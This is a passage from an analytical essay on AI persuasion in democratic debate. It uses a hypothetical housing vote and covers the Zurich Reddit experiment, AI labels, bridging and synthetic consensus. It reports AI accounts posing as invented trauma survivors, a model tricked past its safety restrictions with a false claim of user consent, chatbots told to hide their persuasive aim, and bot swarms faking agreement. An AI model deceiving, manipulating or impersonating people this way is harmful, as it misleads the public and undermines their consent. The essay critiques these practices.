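| Mocks the opponents' traffic figures | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Links to the city's traffic study | 70% | 66% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Gives the date of the vote | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |

A simple majority vote would rank the mocking note first. If a note needs a shared appeal of 0.6, bridging rejects the mocking note and accepts the other two. So bridging does not favour the majority. The opponents are a tenth of the raters but count for half of the score, so a note that every supporter likes still needs approval from a fifth of the opponents. In the simulated election, by contrast, three united residents could ignore the other two.

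Bridging somewhat favours bland content, since the note that gives the date scores highest. This is not a serious problem if raters judge whether a note adds useful context to a particular post, because they can mark an empty note as unhelpful. It matters more in a feed with limited space, where mild posts could crowd out a tenant's angry but important complaint. There is also little evidence so far that bridging a feed does much good, since the bridging algorithm in Stray and colleagues' experiment had no statistically significant effect of its own.

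Bridging also protects only the minorities that its scale can represent. If supporters and opponents both find a note about evictions unhelpful, it will stay hidden even if a few tenants approve of it. Shared approval is also not the same as truth. A correct note that 95% of one side and 15% of the other found helpful would score 0.55 and stay hidden, while a false note that both sides believed would appear. Agreement between opponents is still some evidence of accuracy, because their biases usually pull in opposite directions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites research that found Community Notes and similar tools in Taiwan effective at identifying poor information.

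In 2025, X began a trial in which AI programs write notes and people still rate them. The programs could cover posts that no volunteer has time to check, find sources, or combine competing notes. But a program that learned from the ratings would be rewarded for winning approval from both sides, and for accuracy only as far as raters noticed it. The conspiracy experiments suggest that people often fail to notice when an AI is misleading them. Raters on X can at least check a note's sources before approving it, unless there are more notes than they can read.

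The campaign agent would be a more direct threat. It could have half of its invented neighbours rate notes as opponents of the plan do for months, then approve a note in favour of the plan. The software would then count one group's approval as agreement between the two sides.

### Who decides which questions are factual?

Facts, values and agreement seem to call for different treatment. When there is strong evidence for the answer to a factual question, an operator can defend steering people towards that answer, provided the method would be much less effective if the answer were wrong. Evidence can't settle questions of value, so they allow no such check, and an agent that pushes people towards an answer is campaigning, even if the answer is wise.

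Agreement is valuable mainly when people have to act together. A mediator is easiest to defend if the group wants a joint statement, can reject the one it gets, and can see what the statement leaves out. Agreement is a bad goal for factual questions, where a compromise between a true claim and a false one is still partly false. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group may get an inaccurate statement that everyone endorses.

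Someone must still decide which questions are factual. In the debunking experiments, the researchers did this with software, and GPT-4 helped to decide whether a participant's belief counted as a conspiracy theory. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, another AI system rated 91% of the theories false, 2% true and the rest somewhere in between. Few people would object to such decisions about whether the earth is flat, but more would object if a social network applied the same procedure to a local vote.

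Many questions mix facts and values. How many pupils the housing plan would add to a school is a factual question, but how many pupils make a school overcrowded depends partly on values. An operator that wanted to steer people could call the whole question factual and present its own standard of overcrowding as a correction. But the operator still has to call some claims factual, because otherwise it would treat a forged traffic study and a real one as two points of view. The safest approach is probably to correct narrow claims, publish the evidence and let people challenge the decision.

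This gives the one-sided agent a limited defence. If opponents of the plan believe a false figure about traffic, the company may correct it, even if only opponents then change their minds. But it would also have to look equally hard for supporters' mistakes, including any false promises about rents, and correct those before the vote, because correcting only the errors that hurt the plan is campaigning, even if every correction is true.

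## What do consent and disclosure require, and what do they settle?

People in the debunking and mediation experiments had agreed to take part and knew they were dealing with an AI. This makes the steering in those experiments easier to accept, and it suggests a simple rule for the housing dispute, which is to ask residents first or at least tell them what is happening. A team at the University of Zurich did neither when it experimented on Reddit users, many of whom were angry when they found out.

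### The Zurich experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post their opinions to hear arguments against them, and they award a "delta" to any commenter who changes or seriously challenges their view. Researchers ran an experiment there, using dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* dates the experiment from November 2024 to March 2025. According to the news site The Decoder, the 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas.

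The researchers compared three kinds of AI comment. For generic comments, the AI saw only the post it was answering. For the second kind, they trained it on the forum's style. For personalised comments, a separate language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their history, and the AI tailored its argument to these guesses. In a draft of the results, the success rates were 17% for generic comments and 18% for personalised ones, against about 3% for human commenters. These can't be shares of all the comments, since 137 successes out of 1,783 comments is only 8%. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for other bots or deleted posts. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how persuasive AI is. Even taking its figures at face value, profiling people raised the success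 rate by only one percentage point.

The accounts also claimed identities and personal experiences. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' post telling users about the experiment, lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape at 15, and another that based its argument on claimed experience working at a domestic violence shelter. These stories served as evidence, but readers couldn't check them and would have felt cruel questioning them.

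The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and apologised for breaking the rule. In their defence, they said people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said the forum was happy to help researchers, especially those who asked first.

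Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the project went to the university's ethics committee in April 2024 as research on using AI to reduce polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch found that the researchers did not heed it. The moderators say the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting it again.

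After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. But it called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate given their importance. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed that deceiving people without their consent was low risk, and said that users' reactions showed they had been harmed. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers then apologised to users, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The university's ethics committee said that it would consult online communities before approving such studies. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit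 AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit increased its efforts to verify that users are human.

### Is joining a forum for changing your mind consent?

Unlike the residents in the housing dispute, people who posted on r/changemyview had asked others to try to change their minds, so it would be odd for them to complain just because someone succeeded. But people consent to particular things. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has not agreed to let the surgeon test a new instrument on her. The posters had agreed to hear arguments from people who followed the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI. They had not agreed to let software guess their ethnicity from old posts, or to be swayed by invented stories of suffering.

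People who expect bots on Reddit have not agreed to them, any more than someone who locks a bicycle has agreed to have it stolen. One reader of the Retraction Watch article commented that Reddit is so full of bots that nobody should trust it anyway, but that would not show that users consented. The researchers seem to have recognised that consent was relevant, because they falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent". Alpert and Adams say they did this to get around the models' safety restrictions.

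The study also probably didn't need so much secrecy. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter persuasive content, and still tested a chatbot that concealed what it was promoting. Another reader of the Retraction Watch article, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok, made a similar suggestion for the forum, which was to tell members in advance what kind of secrecy a study would involve and ask whether they accepted it. The reader thought the members would probably have said no, but researchers who don't ask because they expect a refusal can't claim to have had permission.

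### What valid consent requires

Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that research ethics came to require consent partly to prevent a repetition of atrocities such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research principles, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. This means people must be told what will happen to them, understand it, and be free to refuse.

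The housing company could try to meet these conditions by describing the two-sided agent in its terms of service, but few residents would read them, so few would understand what they had agreed to. Facebook's emotion experiment had this problem. Alpert and Adams recall that its defenders said it complied with Facebook's data use policy.

How free people are to refuse depends on what they lose by refusing. If residents could avoid the agent only by leaving the network, they would also lose the place where their neighbours are discussing the vote. They lose almost nothing by using a mute button, but they can use it only after the agent has posted to them at least once. That is probably good enough for an occasional labelled post, just as most people put up with one unwanted leaflet before they put a sign on the letterbox. A mute button would not have been enough in Zurich, because nobody knew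 there was an agent to mute.

### Why a whole population can't consent the way a patient does

Even if every poster on the forum had consented, the comments would have affected other people, because anyone could read them. A statement by critics in the AI Incident Database also lists the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated among those the researchers wronged, and no poster could have consented on behalf of rape survivors or Black men.

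An agent can also influence people who refuse its posts, through their friends. In the earlier model with four residents, the one-sided agent moved person 2 from −1 to −0.2. Person 1, who heard only person 2, moved from −1 to −0.6, because person 1 gives equal weight to their own inner opinion and to what person 2 says, and so picks up half of any change in person 2. Person 1 would have moved just as far if they had muted the agent on the first day.

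People who refuse to hear from an agent still have to live under the rules the vote produces. If the agent persuades enough of their neighbours, it will affect whether apartment buildings go up on their street, even if they muted it.

The agent doesn't need everyone's consent. If it did, a single objector in a city of 100,000 could stop it, along with every canvasser and newspaper, since they too change votes that affect other people. So residents can't insist on being asked before anyone tries to persuade their neighbours, but they can insist that nobody deceive them or secretly compile a profile of them, and each can waive that protection for themselves. But one resident's consent can't settle for the others how the city should conduct an argument that affects everyone.

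### Can a community decide for its members?

A community can make some of these decisions collectively. The forum's rule against undisclosed AI was one such decision, and it already prohibited what the Zurich researchers planned to do. Collective authorisation can cover bystanders and indirect effects, which individual consent can't, because the same rule applies to everyone, including people who would have voted against it.

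That is also why it needs limits. The forum's volunteer moderators can decide what the forum permits, but they probably had no authority to let researchers guess each member's ethnicity. A majority that wants to be profiled shouldn't be able to give up the privacy of a minority that doesn't. The people deciding also need an honest description of the system and a way to reverse the decision later. The moderators' refusal carries more weight than their permission would have, because a refusal leaves members no worse off.

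A city council has a better claim to speak for residents, including those who don't use the network. But the council depends on public opinion for its authority, which gives it a conflict of interest. If it favoured the housing plan and authorised an agent to promote it, any later rise in support would seem to vindicate the council, even though the council had helped to produce that rise. This is less of a problem if the council authorises a two-sided agent for all local disputes over the next four years, because it can't know in advance which side the agent will help in each dispute. Residents who disagree about housing should also find such a rule easier to accept before they know what the first dispute will be.

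### Four things to disclose

Disclosure asks less of an operator than consent does, because the operator only has to inform people and need not wait for an answer. But the demand that AI be "transparent" could refer to at least four different facts. The company's two agents have a label that covers the top two rows of this table, while the campaign agent discloses nothing. An honest operator would have to reveal the following:

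| Fact | Two-sided agent | One-sided agent | Campaign agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is speaking | An AI | An AI | An AI, through several hundred accounts |
| Who runs it | The network's owner | The network's owner | A group that wants the plan to pass |
| Its aim | To help each side state the other's case | The same, or to help the plan pass | To raise support for the plan |
| How it selects | Guesses each resident's side and sends the opposing case | Guesses each resident's side and sends posts only to opponents | Sends posts to everyone and keeps those that coincide with rising support |

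Someone could know any three of these facts and still be badly misled without the fourth. Opponents who saw the one-sided agent's label and knew its target would reasonably assume that supporters were getting the same treatment. On Reddit, an "AI" label would have revealed that the rape survivor was invented, but the poster still would not have known that another model had read their old comments.

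Outsiders can also check some of these facts more easily than others. Whichever of the two aims in the table the company has, it would naturally announce the respectable one. Its choice of audience is harder to misrepresent, because an auditor could set up test accounts on both sides and compare their feeds. Disclosing how the one-sided agent selects people is therefore more useful than disclosing its purpose.

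### Do people notice labels?

People often overlook a plain label disclosing that an AI wrote a text. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), German adults read short nutrition texts written by ChatGPT. For 383 of them, a sentence directly below the text disclosed this. Only 159 of the 383 (41.5%) recalled that the text had named a source, and only 135 (35%) could identify it as an AI. The label had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the text or whether they intended to follow its advice.

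Labels also get lost when people pass information on. König and colleagues asked participants to write a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had read. Of the 569 who did, 17 mentioned AI, although about half of the people in the study had not seen a label. Those who noticed the label were less willing to share the text than those who missed it, but they also tended to be more educated and to know more about nutrition, which may explain the difference.

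People notice a more prominent label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed people an AI label for at least ten seconds before a conversation and kept a banner up throughout it. Of those who saw only this disclosure, 97.8% remembered it correctly. But the disclosure had no measurable effect on how much the conversation changed their minds.

### Do labels reduce persuasion?

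Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies. Everyone got the same chatbot with the same instructions and read that a campaign promoting the policy was contacting them. One group saw no further disclosure, and another saw an AI label. A third saw the label, the chatbot's aim and its instructions, including one not to admit that it was trying to persuade. On a 100-point scale, people moved towards the chatbot's position by an average of 12.6 points with no further disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure.

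The label may have failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. But this can't explain a similar result in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). There, 1,601 Americans read a short message in favour of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. When the message had no label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Telling people that an AI wrote it did not significantly change its persuasive effect, which averaged 9.74 points across all the groups. However, the label called the author an "expert AI model", and "expert" may have offset some distrust.

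Earlier research was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if a label attributed them to an AI. However, Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages don't reliably predict the messages' effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between perception and influence in a study of 2,610 people who used a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A plain AI label had no effect. Explicit warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but barely changed how much it influenced them.

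A warning about sycophancy failed where a statement of the chatbot's aim worked, possibly because people who know which position a chatbot is pushing know which way to correct. People warned about sycophancy don't know which way to correct, and they have to doubt the answers they find most agreeable. The disclosure in the British experiment also revealed an attempt at concealment. Some of the effect may have come from annoyance at that, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A campaign that stated its aim openly would have no concealment to reveal, so it might lose less of its persuasive power.

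Even if a label doesn't reduce persuasion, it can let people decide whether to have the conversation at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to complete at least two rounds, so their experiment can't show how many would have left the conversation. If half of the residents ignored an AI account once they knew what it was, the label would have given them a choice, even if the account persuaded the other half as effectively as before.

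### Honesty has a price

Disclosure can hurt the operator. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In the British experiment, people who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured harsher penalties for it than people who saw only the AI label. The company that labels its account may therefore lose trust, while the campaign group keeps it by posing as invented neighbours. An operator who cares only about winning has a reason not to disclose anything unless forced to.

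Operators can also choose how they describe their purpose. *Unspectacular Feed* mentions research by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect privacy than when it said it used them to save money. The housing company could similarly call the one-sided agent "a project for mutual understanding", and this might be partly true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that statements of purpose should be binding and open to audit. Velez and colleagues suggest auditing chatbots by sending them the same prompts repeatedly and checking whether their answers become more political.

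### The publicity test

An operator can't explain everything to everybody, but the publicity test requires only that whoever influences people could openly announce the method and defend it to them. The test comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asks which principles people would choose for the basic institutions of their society if they had to assume that everyone would know those principles. This rules out principles that work only if people don't know about them. Rawls finds the idea implicit in Kant.

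Thaler and Sunstein adapted the test in *Nudge* (2008). They argue that a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend publicly, because officials who keep such secrets fail to respect the people they govern. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level passes the test, since the manager could post a sign explaining the placement without embarrassment. Subliminal advertising fails, even for a good cause, because people can't see it and so can't monitor it.

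This version is weaker than Rawls's, which requires principles to be public. An official could pass the test for nudges by being ready to defend a nudge that the public never learns about. People who imagine defending their own conduct usually find the defence convincing, so it seems safer to require an actual announcement. An announcement can still keep some details secret. For example, a shop can tell its staff that it uses mystery shoppers without telling them which customers they are. The Zurich researchers could have announced their experiment in this way, but The Decoder reports that they apparently knew the moderators would have refused.

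The two-sided agent passes this test. Its label could read, "We think you support the plan, so here is the best case against it. People who oppose it are seeing the best case for it." Some residents would find this presumptuous, and members of an echo chamber might take it as proof of a plot. But the company could explain its reasons to them, and the agent does not depend on keeping them unaware of what it does.

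For the one-sided agent, the announcement would have to go to both sides: "We are showing opponents the case for the plan, but we are not showing supporters the case against it." If the company had evidence that opponents had heard less of the other side than supporters had, it could publish that evidence and let residents criticise it. If it just wanted the plan to pass, it would have to say so. Newspapers endorse candidates openly, so a network's owner might be able to defend taking a side, but it could no longer present the account as a neutral service. The test can't establish which motive the company has, but it does make the company commit to a reason that others can investigate.

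The campaign agent fails because people would no longer take its neighbours for real ones once the group announced that it had invented them. The group could fix this by deleting the names and photographs and labelling each account "AI, run by the campaign for the housing plan". It could also disclose that it polls the city every week and keeps the messages that seem to work. This would be unusually candid, but the group could defend the testing by pointing out that political campaigns have tested their messages for decades.

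### How an openly announced agent can still steer

The repaired campaign agent would pass the publicity test, but it would still be steering, because its objective would still be to move people toward an opinion the group had picked in advance. It would probably still persuade people. In the British experiment, half of the chatbot's effect remained when people were told exactly what it was trying to do and how.

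Disclosing an aim tells people that something may be missing, but not what. In the earlier example, a newcomer who heard only the four points in favour of the plan became 94% confident in it, when the informed answer was 20%. Knowing how many points were missing would have corrected this, but real residents would know only that a campaign was talking to them. Suppose that, after hearing the four points, they think it equally likely that the campaign has left out six points against the plan or that there are none. Their confidence should then be the average of the two answers, (94% + 20%)/2, or 57%. Disclosure has halved their error, from 74 percentage points to 37, but they still lean towards the plan although the evidence as a whole is against it.

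The announcement would satisfy philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence, but not Klenk, who objects to how the software selects its messages. Both views have some merit here. The residents know who is talking to them and can discount the messages or leave, so they have one fewer serious complaint. But knowing this does not improve the arguments the software selects.

Consent has a similar limit. Suppose 2,000 opponents of the plan read the full announcement and willingly talk to the agent, and 200 of them switch sides, moving the margin by 400 votes. None of the 2,000 can complain that the group deceived them or spoke to them against their will. The residents who lose the vote can't object merely because their neighbours changed their minds, but they might object that one group could hold thousands of conversations at once while nobody on their side could afford to. The 2,000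 could not waive that objection for them, and a clearer label would not answer it.

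## What wrong is done to the public as a whole?

The losing side's complaint about unequal resources doesn't depend on what happened in any one conversation. Suppose the campaign group labels every account, sends only true arguments, talks only to people who consent, and shifts each person's opinion very little, perhaps no more than the covert chatbot did in Velez and colleagues' field experiment. The group has deceived nobody, and everyone still makes their own decision. Several philosophers think such influence can still wrong the public.

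Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising a practice. An interactional criticism concerns what one party does to another, and it rests on the wronged person's individual claim, such as an enslaved person's claim to freedom. A structural criticism concerns the combined effects of many interactions, including who ends up with power, knowledge and resources. No individual has a claim to a particular distribution of these, so a society has to decide together which one it wants. Benn and Lazar examine three common objections to automated influence, about privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and find the structural version of each stronger.

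### From single transactions to the whole system

Benn and Lazar answer the usual privacy objection, that people's data belongs to them, by pointing out that a record of someone's clicks is also a product of the service they were using, so the company has some claim to it too. They think the better objection is to the combined effect of people's separate decisions about sharing data. A predictive model may need training data from only a fifth of a population. If that many residents let the network study how their reading habits relate to their views on housing, its software can guess everyone else's side from the little they can't avoid revealing, so a resident who refuses to share gains almost nothing. Because prediction is profitable, companies also have a reason to record more and more of life, until a few people can look closely at everyone else. Uber's founder, for example, used to show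 off "God View", a display of the location of everyone using the service.

On exploitation, they compare users to millions of people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, with many duplicates. A collector who buys a full set cheaply and pays to assemble it hasn't clearly cheated anyone. Similarly, free use of a social network isn't clearly an unfair exchange for one person's nearly worthless data. But users together supply something extremely valuable and have never bargained over it together. The companies therefore keep most of the profit and decide what anyone may learn from the data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, democratic governments could use the companies' location data only on the companies' terms. In the housing dispute, the network's owner could learn which arguments move renters and which move homeowners, but the city council could not.

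Benn and Lazar's third argument is about "stochastic manipulation", which has only a small chance of changing any one person but a noticeable effect on a group. Suppose a campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of manipulating each of a million people, independently of the others. It will almost certainly manipulate between 900 and 1,100 of them. Benn and Lazar think that each person's complaint is fairly weak, because someone who tries a long shot shows less disrespect than someone who is sure of succeeding. This is debatable. If a fraudster emails a million people and a thousand send money, the fraudster doesn't seem to wrong those thousand any less because everyone else deleted the message. But the structural complaint, that a small group can reliably change what a large one does, doesn't depend on how strong each person's complaint is.

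Attempts to influence people can do harm even when they fail, if others believe they work. Benn and Lazar ask readers to imagine that some of their fellow citizens might be Cylons, the robots in *Battlestar Galactica* that look human but can be reprogrammed by a central controller. People could stop arguing in good faith without knowing how many Cylons there were, or whether there were any. People already tend to think that targeted messages sway others but not themselves. A homeowner who believes software has programmed the city's renters has little reason to listen to them. Critics who exaggerate the power of automated influence therefore add to this harm.

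Benn and Lazar conclude that the main problem is legitimacy, or whether those who hold power have a right to it. Companies acquired this power through private transactions, so they can justify it only by their users' consent. But people who individually click "agree" haven't decided, as a public, who should be able to influence all of them.

### Citizens with little time for politics

Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, is more concerned with inequality among citizens. Equal votes don't make people political equals if some understand far better than others how to use them. Citizens also need what Christiano calls informational power, the ability both to work out how politics bears on their interests and values and to get information to other people. Most have little of it because they have jobs and families, and they sensibly stop gathering political information when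 learning more no longer seems worth the time and effort.

What people know therefore depends a lot on free information, which they pick up without looking for it. Christiano illustrates this with two imaginary groups, Employers and Employees. Employers have to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they talk mostly to one another, so they also learn more from conversation. Employees follow orders at work and hear little about politics from colleagues or friends. Employees are just as intelligent as Employers but get less practice at telling good sources from bad ones. The gap also tends to grow, because people who know something about a subject can see what they still need to find out.

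Algorithmic targeting makes this inequality worse. Wealthy people can most easily pay for it, and their interests often differ from those of the people it reaches. The people with the least free information are also the least able to judge what they receive, so the same message can inform one reader and manipulate another. A property lawyer would read the campaign agent's posts with a knowledge of planning law, while a night-shift cleaner might have no other information on the subject.

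Christiano calls the argument extremely speculative. The part about work has some support, since union members know more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs. But this doesn't show that less-informed people are easier to sway with targeted messages.

One of Christiano's remedies is to require platforms to show everyone some diversity of opinion. Widening exposure would then help reduce inequality if it reached the people with the least information. The two-sided agent might not reach them, since it sends nothing to people who never post. Christiano puts more hope in better schools, stronger unions and workplaces where employees have a say, since people who help run something have a reason to learn about the laws that affect it.

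### Who supplies the arguments?

In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) considers AI that gives genuine reasons for conclusions its operators believe. McKenna doesn't think it is irrational to be persuaded by such a system, but worries about the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss public questions. Nobody can think of every argument alone, so people rely on newspapers, universities and each other to supply a reasonably representative set.

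AI could distort this stock of arguments for two reasons. First, writing and circulating arguments used to take time and labour, which limited how many any one actor could contribute, and AI weakens that limit. Second, only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models. Those companies could come to determine the balance of arguments on a subject, even if they meant well and promoted only what they thought was true. If they were mistaken, people might have few rival arguments left with which to correct them.

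*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that the suppliers of AI models could gain power even if every user had equal access to the models. If both housing campaigns relied on one company's model, the company could favour the plan without running a campaign, by making the model slightly worse at arguing against apartments. Models that anyone can download make this less likely, but Schroeder and colleagues note that they also make covert swarms easier to run.

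*Polarization by Design* (2025) uses a mathematical model to describe another danger. In the model, an elite can pay to change public opinion before a majority vote decides policy, which gives it a reason to keep the public divided. If 51% of voters support a policy, the elite can reverse the result by changing the minds of slightly more than 1% of voters. If 80% support it, more than 30% would have to switch. An elite that may want a different policy next year therefore prefers a narrow majority, and cheaper persuasion lets it reach one faster. The model is only theoretical, but it describes a public that still votes freely yet no longer constrains the people in power.

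### When one speaker sounds like a crowd

People also need to know what their fellow citizens think, and they judge this partly by how many people they see expressing a view. Schroeder and colleagues warn of "synthetic consensus", in which artificial accounts create an illusion of widespread agreement. CASA's *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, a research centre's summary of their article, stresses that this can change beliefs and norms whether or not the individual claims are false.

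Suppose 1,000 residents post about the housing plan, 400 for it and 600 against. The campaign group then adds 300 accounts, each of which posts one true statement in favour of the plan without disclosing who runs the account. A reader now sees 700 of 1,300 accounts, or 54%, supporting the plan. Every added statement is true, but a plan that most of these residents oppose now appears to have majority support.

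Suspicious readers can't fully correct for this. Someone who knows that up to 300 of the supporters may be artificial, but not how many are, can conclude only that real support among the people posting is between 40% and 54%, and so no longer knows which side has the majority. The campaign has made everyone's honest posts less informative, including those of the plan's real supporters, whom opponents can now dismiss as bots. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to make such false accusations, and suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust.

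Artificial crowds can also make a group's decisions worse. Marcus, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, argues that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on independent voices. Suppose 101 residents vote on which of two drainage schemes would prevent more flooding, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 15 of them instead follow an artificial crowd that supports the wrong scheme, that falls to about 60%, which is no better than letting one resident decide. If the crowd supported the right scheme, the vote would be more reliable than before, but only because the operator happened to be right.

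Even without inventing people, a campaign could have an AI write a different post each day for each of 300 real supporters, who would agree with every word and publish it under their own names. Readers would still mistake one source for 300 separate judgements. Campaigns have long handed out form letters, but readers can recognise those by their identical wording.

Widening exposure can also mislead people about how many others hold each view. If 90% of a city opposes a plan and a feed gives both sides equal space, residents may think the city is evenly split. The two-sided agent mostly avoids this because it posts from a single labelled account, which readers are unlikely to mistake for many people. A feed that promoted posts by many real supporters would be more misleading, although the company could reduce the problem by showing a reliable poll beside the posts.

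### Hasn't influence always been unequal?

Parties, newspapers and advertisers have always had more influence than ordinary citizens. The owner of a town's only newspaper could decide which letters to print. Christiano also doubts that algorithms are as different from older methods as critics say. With older methods too, viewers don't know how advertisers choose what to show them, and canvassers note who supports the other side so they can avoid reminding those people to vote. The difference is that campaigns now have more data and can use it faster and more precisely.

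This history is a good reason not to treat AI as the origin of political inequality, but it doesn't make the inequality acceptable. *Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026) draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that citizens need equal opportunities to influence politics as well as equal votes. Social networks are far from providing this. Brown cites research on Twitter in which the top 1% of users got more attention than the other 99% combined. Brown proposes that platforms guarantee every verified account a minimum audience for a few political posts a week, though readers could still ignore them.

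AI removes one old limit on campaigns. A group that wanted to talk to the whole city used to need hundreds of people willing to knock on doors, and an unpopular cause had trouble finding them unless it was rich. Campaigns can now use software to argue for any cause, however unpopular. But the same software is available to a tenants' association that could never have afforded canvassers, so AI might reduce some inequalities between campaigns while increasing the power of the companies that supply the models and run the feeds.

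### White on control and value collapse

White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, challenges many critics' assumption that persuasive technology controls what people do by seizing their attention automatically. Attention doesn't divide neatly into what people choose to notice and what grabs them, White argues, because motives and past rewards also direct it. White adds that targeted advertising mostly fails, citing reports that about a third of clicks on display advertisements are fraudulent or accidental, and that the share of people who click on banner advertisements has fallen from 44% in 1994 to less than 1%. These figures show that people can ignore advertisements, but they are weaker evidence about conversational AI, which has persuaded people much more effectively once they were talking to it.

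White describes the harm as damage to people's values, using an idea from the philosopher Nguyen. Someone might join Twitter to make friends, find that it counts followers, and gradually start to care about the count instead. This is value capture, in which a simple measure replaces a richer value. Value collapse follows if the person loses the motive to look elsewhere, though they still could, and ignores anything the measure leaves out, including experiences that might have revealed its faults.

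As evidence, White describes an experiment in which people learned to associate a colour with money. The colour later slowed them down when it appeared during a different task, even though it was no longer relevant. White admits that this is very different from using social media. The experiment supports the claim that rewards can direct attention, but not the claim that feeds simplify people's values.

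If White is right, widening exposure carries a similar risk. The two-sided agent's target is the share of residents who can state the other side's argument, which is only part of understanding their neighbours. If the company gave each resident a weekly "understanding score", some would memorise the case for apartments as students memorise answers for a test, without giving the renters any more thought. The company might also mistake a high average score for proof that residents understood one another.

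A company can have too much power over a public without controlling any member of it. White's criticism barely weakens Benn and Lazar's argument, since they also doubt that companies control individuals remotely. White accepts their point that influence can fail with most people and still have large effects overall, and adds that a few companies may end up shaping what whole populations regard as success or health.

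### The power to choose the mix

A company that chooses the mix of views for a billion people has the same power as one that steers them. A change in the mix that altered the opinions of one user in 1,000 would affect a million people. Political philosophers call it domination when someone can interfere with others at will without answering to them, even if the interference never happens. On this view, residents can object to the two-sided agent as long as its owner could quietly turn it into the one-sided agent.

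Good intentions don't remove this complaint. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, argues that those who govern people through algorithms must pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to govern. The two-sided agent may well meet the first standard and still lack authority, just as a stranger could mark every exam in the city fairly without having the authority to mark them. The complaint is weaker against a small forum than against a network with a billion users, because the forum's owner affects few people and they can easily leave.

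A company could limit its own discretion by adopting a public rule. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that AI answers to questions of value should win approval that is as high and as equal as possible across the different sides. Outsiders could check this with surveys, and the sides would be drawn from the actual spread of public opinion, not from the company's preferences. The paper acknowledges the objection that treating unequal groups equally may preserve the status quo, but notes that people often disagree about which side has more power. Such a rule would make abuse easier to detect, though the company would still choose whether to adopt it and could later drop it.

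Competition would let users leave. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power* calls for software that arranges feeds on behalf of users instead of advertisers. If residents could choose among many of these services, no single owner would set the mix for the whole city. However, many might choose one that agreed with them, as most liberals and conservatives did when researchers offered them slanted chatbots. Benn and Lazar fear a race to the bottom, in which only companies large enough to stifle competition can afford to restrain themselves. And if the rival services used the same few AI models, much of the power would move to the companies that made the models. Competition would probably reduce domination, but it would also somewhat reduce people's exposure to other views.

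Benn and Lazar are even warier of governments, which already have great power over citizens, often regulate technology badly, and have borders that online networks cross. They call the result an impasse. This seems too pessimistic, because democratic control doesn't require officials to run the feed or see anyone's data. A legislature could set general rules for the mix, leave the company to apply them, and have an independent body check the results.

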